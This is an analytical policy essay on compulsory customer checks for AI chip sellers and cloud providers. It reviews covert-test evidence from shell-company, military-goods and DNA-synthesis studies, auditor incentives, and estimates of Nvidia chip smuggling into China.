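If refused buyers move to the least careful seller, one answer is to require every seller to check its buyers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed this for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify their customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips. Several AI developers had made voluntary safety promises to the White House, but Egan and Heim thought these would change little in the rest of the industry.

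Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to exclude ordinary customers. Providers would have to identify customers above it, keep records, and report those that matched official descriptions of high risk. Providers already bill by the hour for each chip, so they could use their bills to roughly estimate how many calculations a customer had run. The government would have to revise the threshold as training methods became more efficient. Providers would also need to share information about customers, because a customer could otherwise split its work among several providers and stay below the threshold at each. Egan and Heim therefore wanted official guidance on how to share this information without breaking competition law.

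They preferred this to a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese customers. They argued that a ban would take business from American cloud companies and push China to build its own supply, while a provider that knows its customers can limit the largest users and cut off any of them immediately. That flexibility is an advantage over hardware controls, but it depends on the provider detecting front companies.

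In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) compared computing providers to banks, which must identify their customers and keep records to prevent money laundering, and to airlines, which must check passengers' identities. They argued that providers could tell, mostly from information they already had, whether a customer was training a large model or only running one, and how much computing power the customer used. They acknowledged that providers couldn't verify finer details, such as which data went into the training, without seeing the customer's code and data.

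A compulsory check also changes a seller's incentives, because officials can punish the seller for skipping it without having to find a diverted chip. Suppose an inspector reviews one sale in 50 and fines the seller $5 million if it skipped a required visit. Skipping the visit then has an expected cost of $100,000, twice the $50,000 the visit would cost. The inspector needs only the seller's records to find a skipped visit, which is much easier than tracing a diverted server to a data centre in Shanghai.

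The remote-access rule of November 2026 does some of what Egan and Heim wanted, but only for data centres abroad. A Chinese firm that loses access to rented chips in Johor could try to rent others in Virginia, where a less careful cloud company might accept it even if more careful ones refuse. This gap is the clearest remaining argument for a general duty on providers.

Those who would leave the checks to companies make several counterarguments. *Self-Regulation*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, discusses regulation in general and argues that fixed government rules suit fast-changing technology badly and that self-regulation costs the economy and the government less. A cloud company can change its fraud checks within a day of discovering a new trick, whereas a regulator may need a year to amend a rule. Compulsory checks are also hardest for small providers, which have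 fewer staff to carry them out, and require innocent customers to hand over more information.

A rule can also drive customers abroad, which is displacement between countries instead of shops. Heim and colleagues say the success of their scheme depends on other countries adopting it, since AI companies could otherwise move their work to places with weaker oversight. This risk is lowest while American companies design nearly all of the best chips and the US government can attach conditions to their export. It would become much more serious if another country could supply comparable computing power.

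The Responsible Care studies also partly support the sceptics. Certification was compulsory for every member after 2005, but it did not measurably change pollution or accidents. A law that only required cloud companies to have a customer policy, and auditors to confirm that the policy existed, could easily have as little effect. It would work better if inspectors sampled actual customers and tried to establish who owned them.

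Overall, the evidence favours making the basic checks compulsory. The objections about speed and cost are good reasons to keep the rule short and the threshold high, but not to leave the checks voluntary, because a voluntary code can't force sellers that ask no questions to join. A cloud company that asks for ownership records today may also lose the customer to a rival that doesn't. If both had to ask, the company would risk much less business by taking further voluntary measures, such as checking six months later whether the same tenant was still using the machines.

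## What covert tests and field experiments show about customer checks

Making every seller check its buyers helps only if the checks catch barred buyers, and a seller's own figures can't show whether they do. Suppose a cloud company reports that it turned away 300 of last year's 10,000 applicants. It may have caught nearly all the barred applicants if there were 320 of them, but at most one in ten if there were 3,000. The company doesn't know how many there were, because it never learns about the ones it failed to recognise.

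A covert test avoids this problem. Researchers or officials pose as customers whom the seller should refuse or question, and count how many sellers do so. If 40 of 50 sellers ship without asking anything, the failure rate is 80%, and calculating it doesn't require an estimate of how many real smugglers there are. The sellers don't know they are being tested, so they have no reason to be more careful than usual.

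The tests described here involved firms that set up companies for clients, sellers of military components, and laboratories that make DNA to order. None involved a chip seller, a cloud company or an AI developer, so how far the results apply to AI depends on how similar those businesses are to the ones tested.

### Requests for anonymous companies

The largest test concerned shell companies, which have no real business and exist mainly to hold assets or bank accounts. Most are legal, but criminals can launder money or evade sanctions through one whose owner can't be traced. Such a company could also hide the Chinese parent of a firm that buys servers or opens an account with an AI developer. Under international rules, the authorities must be able to find the real owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that set up companies ask their customers for identity documents.

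For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. Each email came from an invented consultant who wanted a company, stressed confidentiality and asked which documents were necessary. In the basic version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In another, he came from a country known for corruption and advised on government purchasing. In a third, he worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia and came from a country that the researchers associated with terrorist financing. The researchers chose at random which version each firm received, so any large difference in the replies must come from the email itself.

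Each time, the firm should have asked for a certified copy of a passport or similar document, or declined. Of the firms that replied, 22% asked for no identification, and 48% fell short of the international standard. The table gives the results for the international sample, which included only a few American firms. The researchers ran a separate experiment on 1,722 other firms in the United States.

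| Customer in the email | Emails | Offered a company without identification | Asked for some identification | Refused | Didn't reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 8.7% | 35.3% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 29.1% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 26.4% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Offered to pay extra for confidentiality | 381 | 6.0% | 31.8% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
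| Mentioned international penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 35.2% | 7.6% | 49.6% |

Under the rules, firms should check riskier customers more closely, but they mostly didn't. The consultant who posed an obvious corruption risk got offers that required no identification about as often as the low-risk consultant did, and fewer firms asked him for documents. The apparent terrorist financier had more difficulty getting offers, but about one in 18 emails still brought him an offer of an untraceable company.

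If the silent firms didn't reply because they distrusted the customer, the system works much better than the replies suggest. Findley and colleagues tested this by sending a harmless follow-up under another name to firms that had never answered, asking only whether they were still in business. Over 90% ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. But the terrorism email went unanswered 13 percentage points more often than the low-risk one. Since the firms were assigned at random, that gap probably reflects firms that refused by not replying.

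When the customer offered to pay more, firms asked for certified documents less often, 14.2% of the time against 18.9% without the offer. But they also offered service without identification less often, though that change could be chance. The evidence is therefore less clear than the researchers' conclusion that extra payment can bribe a significant share of firms. Threats had an effect only when they involved a domestic enforcer. Mentioning penalties from the Financial Action Task Force, the international standard-setter, made no clear difference. In the American sample, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, cut offers of service without identification from 11.1% to 7.6%.

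Findley and colleagues converted the failure rates into the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get an untraceable company. This number is one divided by the failure rate, so a rate of 8.4% gives 12. At that rate, a customer who wrote to 25 firms would have an 89% chance of at least one offer, if the firms decided independently. The number was 7.8 in rich countries outside the tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens. Untraceable companies were therefore easiest to get in these rich countries and hardest in tax havens, the reverse of what many people would expect. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues likewise found that firms in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, complied less than those in developing countries.

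### What ten years of new rules changed

The shell-company results complicate the case for compulsory checks, because the firms broke an international rule that already existed. Enforcement of that rule varied by jurisdiction. Firms in several jurisdictions that licensed and supervised them complied almost perfectly, while firms in the United States, which didn't license them, complied poorly. Of the 1,722 firms in the American sample, only ten asked for certified documents.

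*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Governments had tightened their laws on company ownership since the first experiment. The share of emails that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that led to a request for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Outright refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, a small improvement. The second experiment used a more thorough search to find firms, and some of the original firms had closed, so it would be rash to conclude that checks got worse, but there is little sign that they improved overall.

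One possible reason is that many of the new laws created public registers of owners without requiring anyone to check the entries. The British register, for example, listed an owner called Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". A chip supplier or AI developer that looks up a customer's owner in such a register learns only what the customer entered.

The same paper compares the strictness of each jurisdiction's laws in 2010 with its firms' behaviour in the first experiment. Firms in stricter jurisdictions did better, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation. The United States and, to a lesser degree, Britain had much stricter laws than their firms' behaviour would suggest. Rules seem to have little effect unless someone supervises the firms that must follow them.

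In a related experiment, the researchers asked banks and intermediaries about opening accounts. Banks are closely regulated and have large compliance departments, yet Nielson (2021), summarising the early results, called them "remarkably insensitive to risk in opening accounts". According to a summary of the published version, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2025), *Banking Bad?*, banks reacted only slightly to the risk attached to a customer's country, and the prospect of more revenue didn't easily sway them. The revenue result is mildly encouraging for large cloud companies. It suggests that staff at a big, regulated firm follow a routine instead of weighing each customer's profit against the risk, so the outcome depends on how good the routine is.

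### Covert purchases of military and dual-use goods

The closest precedent for chip sellers is an investigation by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. From May 2008 to June 2009, its investigators posed as buyers for a front company and tried to obtain sensitive goods from American manufacturers and distributors. *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz, 2009), which was presented to a House subcommittee, describes 12 cases. The goods included a switch that can detonate nuclear weapons, a chip that helps steer guided missiles, and night-vision equipment that US troops were using.

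The investigators bought the goods in ten of the cases, paying between $78 and $3,600 each and about $14,300 in total. In another case, a distributor lent them two military radios free of charge. In the last case, they found the item too expensive, but the seller confirmed that it would have made the sale.

Selling these goods inside the United States was legal, and sellers had no duty to investigate a domestic buyer. They could be liable only if they knew or had reason to know that the buyer planned to export the goods illegally or represented a foreign government. Any further check was therefore voluntary.

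Several sellers had such measures, which failed at different points. One distributor claimed on its website to check for military identification but never asked for any. A seller of body armour noticed a discrepancy in the order, made one phone call about the payment, and went ahead. Another seller searched public records for the invented buyer and saw nothing suspicious. The maker of the missile-steering chip trained its staff, hired export consultants and sent people to conferences, but it had no procedure for confirming that a domestic customer was real. Most of that effort went into export rules, but the investigators were posing as a domestic buyer.

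The maker of another component, a sensor that bomb makers can use, told the GAO that the order had shown none of BIS's published red flags, and Kutz agreed. Checking for red flags catches only buyers who display them, and a competent smuggler can read the same list. Some of the red flags that BIS added for AI chips in 2025 should be harder to avoid. For example, a buyer who has to show that a data centre has enough power and cooling needs a real facility or a much more elaborate cover story.

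The distributor that forgot to ask for military identification had promised in its contract with the manufacturer that it would always ask. The manufacturer learned of the lapse only because the GAO reported it, and then stopped the distributor from selling the product. Contract terms like these, which chip suppliers also rely on, can evidently have consequences when the supplier learns of a breach.

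The GAO then mailed dummy versions of some goods to a country known for passing on such shipments, and US customs let the boxes through uninspected. Officials said they couldn't search every parcel and traveller leaving the country. A seller that mistakenly approves a barred buyer therefore can't rely on customs to stop the shipment.

Kutz's testimony doesn't include the number of sellers who refused. The 12 successes could have come from 12 attempts or from 100, so the investigation shows that determined buyers could get these goods but not how often sellers failed to stop them. The sellers also weren't a random sample. The investigators chose goods that smugglers were known to want, and several of the sellers had already received official warnings or attracted illegal buyers, which makes the lapses more worrying.

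### Orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem much like that of chip suppliers. Almost all their customers are legitimate researchers, but a few could use the product to make a dangerous virus or toxin. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, have voluntarily screened orders at their own expense for nearly two decades. Under its protocol, members compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. US guidance has also advised companies that find a worrying sequence to contact the customer's institution and confirm that the research is legitimate.

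Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this system in 2023 and first circulated their results in 2024. They placed orders with 38 companies for material related to either the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, or the toxin ricin (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026, *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*). Law enforcement knew about the test in advance. The researchers designed the orders so that a company that fully followed the US guidance would notice them. The customer had no publications in molecular biology, and the delivery address was an office without a laboratory.

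Of the 38 companies, 36 shipped. According to an opinion piece in DC Journal, 12 of the 13 IGSC members shipped, which means 24 of the 25 other companies did too. The two groups didn't receive identical orders, so these figures can't show whether membership makes a company more careful, but membership wasn't enough to prevent shipment. Only one of the 36 asked for proof that someone had authorised the work. It asked because of the ricin, and shipped the influenza material without comment.

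The researchers later retested eight American companies outside the consortium, several weeks after law enforcement was due to have spoken to them about the first results. All eight shipped the order, and none verified the customer's identity or reported the order. With only eight companies, the true failure rate could be lower than 100%. If it were 70%, all eight would still fail about 6% of the time. Even 70% would be a bad result for companies that had apparently just been warned.

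Everything the companies shipped was legal to sell, as Esvelt (2024) told the Senate. Several IGSC members said afterwards that they had detected the sequences and shipped anyway, because the products were legal and they would lose customers to less careful competitors if they demanded authorisation. The test couldn't distinguish a company that detected the sequences and chose to ship from one that failed to detect them. So "36 of 38 failed" is accurate if the standard is the guidance, but misleading if readers take it to mean that the screening software detected nothing.

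For chip suppliers, the most useful part of the study may be the companies' explanation, because the sellers themselves report the incentive problem that economists describe. Edison and colleagues argue that only a legal duty solves this problem. They report that after France publicised a rule in 2024 covering some of these products, companies serving French researchers began adopting screening tools that they had previously declined, even when the tools were free. This is what the economists' theory would predict, but the claim needs independent support because they give no figures for it and Esvelt helped to found a project that offers free screening.

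IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* also concludes that two decades of promoting voluntary measures haven't produced enough screening. It estimates that risk would fall meaningfully once about 80% of providers screened their orders, provided that nobody could tell which ones did. A buyer who risks exposure with every order might then give up before finding a provider that doesn't screen. This is more optimistic than assuming that a refused buyer simply tries the next firm, and it depends mostly on buyers not knowing which providers screen. Smugglers of AI chips can tell each other which distributors check their customers, and they may lose only some time when an attempt fails.

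### Testing the screening software

A covert order tests the whole company, from the software to the employee who decides whether to ship. Researchers can also test the software alone, with the companies' cooperation. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) did this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They tested whether the software that DNA companies use to recognise dangerous orders would still recognise harmful proteins after AI design tools had altered them.

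Researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. Thousands got through. The researchers then worked with the suppliers to update the software before publishing, and tested it again. GlobalSpec, a trade site, reports that the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The sequences existed only as computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have worked.

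Such a test can include tens of thousands of cases, compared with 38 in the covert test, and can be rerun after every repair. It also helps the people who have to fix the software by identifying the exact cases it missed. But it can't measure what a company does with an alarm. The IGSC members that noticed the influenza sequences and shipped them anyway could have had perfect software. The 97% is also hard to judge without knowing how many harmless orders the repaired systems flag, since staff who get too many false alarms will start approving orders without checking them.

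### Who chooses and pays the inspector

Covert tests cover the moment of sale. Checking what happens afterwards depends on inspectors, who may have their own reasons not to find anything. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

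Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do in most of the world. Plants in the trial's control group paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

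- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had engineers repeat the auditors' readings at some plants under the old system. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit.

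The changes cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came because the new rules removed the incentive to lie, not because good auditors replaced bad ones.

The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. On a common measure of water pollution, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment. Those plants averaged 191 against a legal limit of 30, which helps explain why the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off as a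 punishment. Honest reports might have changed nothing without a regulator willing to do that.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but other things could have changed at the same time. The researchers think some of the changes would be weak alone. An auditor who faces rechecks but still depends on the plant for next year's contract has a reason to stay lenient.

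The trial may also explain why outside certification added so little to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code. A certifier chosen and paid by the company it audits is in much the same position as a Gujarat auditor under the old system.

A supplier's sales staff arguably have a worse conflict of interest when they inspect a customer than the Gujarat auditors had. The auditors risked losing one client's fee, but a salesperson who reports missing servers may lose the commission on the customer's next order, and the employer may lose the order. An inspector can weaken the check without lying, by giving plenty of notice or accepting an excuse for a locked room. Nvidia's site inspections would be more convincing if the people doing them had no stake in sales.

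The trial suggests how a supplier could arrange that. Someone outside the sales department would assign the inspectors, pay them the same whatever they found, and send a second team to a random fifth of the sites. If an inspector falsified five reports, there would be a 67% chance that the second team visited at least one of those sites (1 − 0.8^5). The second team would have to arrive soon and unannounced, and someone would have to be willing to cut off a customer who failed, a role the regulator had in Gujarat.

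### Small strangers and large customers

The buyers in all the covert tests were small and unknown. A shell company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, the GAO's most expensive purchase cost $3,600, and the DNA for the influenza virus cost about $3,000. Few sellers will spend hours investigating an order of that size. An unknown buyer ordering $5 million of AI servers can expect a credit check, several calls and perhaps a visit, so the failure rates in these tests may well be higher than they would be among chip sellers.

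The covert purchases could also understate how often sellers accept a thin explanation. The profit on a large order gives a seller a much stronger reason to accept one, and none of the purchases tested this. The GAO got price quotes for larger quantities, including 100 of the nuclear-capable switches, but a quote commits a seller to very little, and some might have asked more questions before shipping. Small test purchases are more representative for AI developers, since selling cheap accounts to strangers is a large part of their ordinary business.

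Another weakness of tests that send in only suspicious customers is that a seller who ignores everybody gets a perfect score. American law firms in the shell-company experiment left 83% of the emails unanswered, which made them look safer than they probably were. A fair test also needs customers who look honest. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the engineering biology research consortium EBRC, set out a plan for this kind of comparison in 2024 and 2025, in which customers with different attributes would order sequences of different risk.

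Investigators can invent a consultant in a week, but it is much harder to imitate an established cloud company with a data centre, staff and three years of paid invoices. A seller may ask such a company fewer questions because it knows the company, which can divert far more chips than a newcomer could. Megaspeed, for example, was large enough for Nvidia to inspect its sites. A customer may also buy chips honestly and begin renting them to a barred company a year later. A test with an invented buyer would not reveal that, however carefully the seller had handled the original order.

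## How much is diverted: estimates of smuggled chips and barred model use

A covert test can show how often sellers let a suspicious buyer through, but the number of chips that reach barred buyers also depends on how many smugglers try and how much they order. Smugglers try to leave no trace, so nobody can count the chips directly. Published figures for China range from 56 chips to the equivalent of more than a million. The low figures count only chips that researchers found in documents, while the high ones are estimates that include chips nobody found.

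### Chips named in public records

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records for purchases of restricted Nvidia chips and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the period as 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. These were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

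Other estimates run to billions of dollars. The main reason for the difference is that C4ADS counts a chip only if a document names it. If a university orders a $5 million laboratory system containing eight H100s, and the contract mentions only "computing equipment", C4ADS can't count any of the chips. The buyers had in fact bundled the 56 chips into contracts worth millions. Private technology companies, which are probably the largest buyers, don't have to publish tenders. C4ADS believes its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, so it makes sense to treat them as a minimum.

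C4ADS also discusses the $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed reportedly imported from 2022 to 2025. That figure is the total value of the imports, not an estimate of how much the company diverted.

Another weakness of public tenders is that a buyer who asks for a chip may never get it. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen and traced a network of 374 companies. Military units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, which adds that the records don't show whether the buyers received controlled chips. The period starts three years before the controls, so some requests were presumably for chips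 that were legal to sell at the time.

Nvidia raised a similar objection to an earlier set of tenders, arguing that they specified products exported before the restrictions and that the quantities were "a negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide", as quoted in TechSpot's *Resellers are enabling China to access Nvidia AI chips*. The point about old stock is reasonable for the A100, which Chinese firms could buy freely until October 2022 and may have resold since, but not for the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia launched well after the controls began. The point about quantity is true of the chips in the tenders, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many chips were never listed in a tender.

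### Estimates that start from known cases

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the most detailed estimate of the total in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer B200 counts as more than two. At the average price in the two largest cases that Epoch AI lists, 660,000 H100-equivalents would be worth about $11 billion.

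Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways, starting either from chips that left the legal supply chain or from chips on sale in China. For the first estimate, it collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90% of the computing power.

The larger is a US prosecution of people who worked for the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, but the only amount they expressly say reached China is $510 million worth, in April and May 2025. They also allege, without giving an amount, that most of the servers the company ordered for the defendants went to China. This was the largest indictment of its kind when Epoch AI wrote. The figures are official, but they cover one alleged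 scheme rather than the whole flow.

The other large case is Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's inspectors recorded about 86,000 at its sites, which leaves about 50,000 unexplained. Jensen Huang has since said that Nvidia "counted every one", so the size of the gap is disputed.

Epoch AI then had to guess what share of all diversion these cases represent. It took a median of 25%, partly because researchers have estimated detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. The upper end of its range is 80% in the main text but 60% in a note. A rough version of the calculation shows how much depends on this number. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. The middle of both ranges, plus the smaller cases, comes to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Taking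 off a fifth for inaccurate reports, as Epoch AI does, leaves 152,000:

- If investigators found 80% of the diversion, the total is 152,000 / 0.8 = 190,000.
- If they found 25%, it is 152,000 / 0.25 = 608,000.
- If they found 10%, it is 152,000 / 0.1 = 1,520,000.

Epoch AI's own simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number, gave a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that width comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. The total also depends on the Megaspeed dispute. In the rough calculation at 25%, it is about 430,000 if none of the missing chips went to China and about 780,000 if all of them did.

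Epoch AI defends a fairly high detection rate because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier shipments. This seems right, but using a single rate may still produce a misleading estimate. A scheme worth $2 billion involves more employees, warehouses and bank transfers than one worth $2 million, so investigators are more likely to find it. If they have already found most of the large schemes and few of the small ones, dividing the detected total by 25% gives an estimate that is too high.

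### Estimates that start from sellers in China

The alternative is to estimate how many businesses in China sell restricted chips and how many each one sells. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used this approach for 2024 in a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled, with a median of about 140,000. They described this as a distribution of possible outcomes extrapolated from known cases, and warned against reading it as a total of confirmed cases.

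Estimates of the number of sellers come from journalists. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising the chips online and made contact with 25. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them, and spoke to 11. Sales per shop are much harder to establish. Epoch AI, which borrowed this part of the CNAS model, assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Typical values within those ranges, 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, would give 120,000 chips a year. That could be too high, because a seller who tells a reporter about a 2,000-chip order may be exaggerating, and two shops may be advertising the same stock. It could also be too low, because some companies arrange their own imports. Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of the chips go through sellers whom journalists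 could in principle find, and scaled up its result accordingly.

This method gave Epoch AI a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the one based on diversion cases. It acknowledges that averaging narrows the range. The narrower range would be justified if the two methods had unrelated errors, but they rely partly on the same press reports, and five cases appear in both lists. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the averaged range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

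The newsletter ChinaTalk has also made an estimate, by projecting the CNAS figure forward to 2025. Epoch AI compares all three, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Year and source | Smuggled chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| 2024, Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025, ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
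| 2025, Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |

The medians are fairly close, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS work. Estimated growth also depends on the unit. In Epoch AI's figures, the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their total computing power tripled because smugglers switched to newer chips.

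These estimates can't show whether company checks got better or worse. Nvidia was selling more chips in 2025, and for several months the US government also restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, which gave Chinese buyers another reason to turn to smugglers. The ranges are also so wide that even if a new check had kept 50,000 H100-equivalents a year out of China, the effect would not be detectable, because the uncertainty is more than a million.

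### The share of China's computing power

The share of China's computing power that came from smuggling may matter more for policy than the number of smuggled chips. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up 1% to 40% of the capacity China acquired in 2024 for training models, with a median of 10%. For running models, the median was 6%. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's computing power at the end of 2025, and its upper bound would be more than half.

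Part of the disagreement is over which total to use as the denominator. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. Epoch AI's 660,000 would be just under a quarter of that total.

The smuggling estimates leave out remote access. Epoch AI counts only hardware that physically entered China, because renting chips abroad was generally legal when it made its estimate. Some of these rentals have required a licence since November 2026. A Chinese company that now rents chips in Johor through a front company would be diverting them, but none of these estimates would include those chips.

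### Customs records that don't match

Every legal shipment between two countries should appear as an export in one country's records and as an import in the other's. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

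A gap like this can arise because a smuggler in Malaysia has good reason to misdescribe the servers or declare a different destination, while the importer in China can usually declare the chips honestly because selling them there is legal.

The gap could also have innocent explanations. Import values normally include freight and insurance, but even a 10% difference would explain only $0.06 billion of it. Indirect routes could explain more. If a server goes from Malaysia to China through Singapore, Malaysia may record an export to Singapore while China records an import from Malaysia. Servers without restricted chips could lawfully take the same route. Epoch AI describes the gap as "consistent with" smuggling, and the evidence hardly supports a stronger claim.

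The gap offers a partial check on the larger estimates. At the average price in Epoch AI's two largest cases, $3.2 billion would buy about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or about 95,000 if the importers declared grey-market prices twice as high. Either figure would fit within a total of 660,000 for all routes, but this is only mild support for that total because both would also fit within many others.

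A sudden rise in shipments to a transit country is weaker evidence. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of GPUs to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*. But Malaysia was building large data centres of its own, and buyers everywhere had reason to stock up before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in May. Customs codes are also so broad that they can't, on their own, distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops, as Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out. A researcher can learn more from records of individual shipments that describe the goods. In earlier work with the New York Times, C4ADS found that a Vietnamese company had imported servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips, and had then shipped out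 similar hardware.

### What grey-market prices can show

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell in China for up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In the two deals for which it gives both prices, the multiples were about 1.3 and 2.1. Without export controls, competition would push the resale price down towards the normal price, so the premium roughly measures how much trouble and risk the controls add.

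At those multiples, servers that normally sell for $5 million go for $7.5 million to $10 million. The extra $2.5 million to $5 million has to cover brokers, transport and the risk of losing the goods, but it leaves plenty for a convincing front company, so a $50,000 site visit has to be quite thorough to expose the buyer.

The price of smuggled chips doesn't show how many are sold. A premium of 100% could mean that few chips get through, or that many do and Chinese companies want even more. The premium should rise if better checks stop more shipments, but also if Chinese companies start larger training projects. It can fall without any change in smuggling when a legal alternative appears. For example, demand for grey-market chips seemed to weaken when the US government lifted the H20 restrictions in July 2025. Prices are most useful over short periods when little else changes, such as the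 weeks after a supplier halts shipments to a country.

### Overlap between lists of cases

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method could replace the guess about detection rates. Suppose prosecutors have a list of 60 smuggling cases, journalists have a list of 40, and 8 cases are on both. The journalists found 8 of the prosecutors' 60 cases, or 13.3%. If they also found 13.3% of all cases, their 40 cases imply a total of:

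60 × 40 / 8 = 300

The two lists contain 92 different cases between them (60 + 40 − 8), so about 208 would remain undiscovered.

This method works only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make a case more or less likely to be on the other. Journalists learn of some cases from indictments, and prosecutors learn of some from the news, so the real overlap is probably too large. If there were 300 cases but shared information had raised the overlap from 8 to 24, the formula would give only 100. The estimate would be too high if the lists covered different kinds of smuggling. For example, prosecutors might concentrate on billion-dollar server deals while journalists talk to people who carry a few chips in a suitcase. If that reduced the overlap to 2, the formula would give 1,200.

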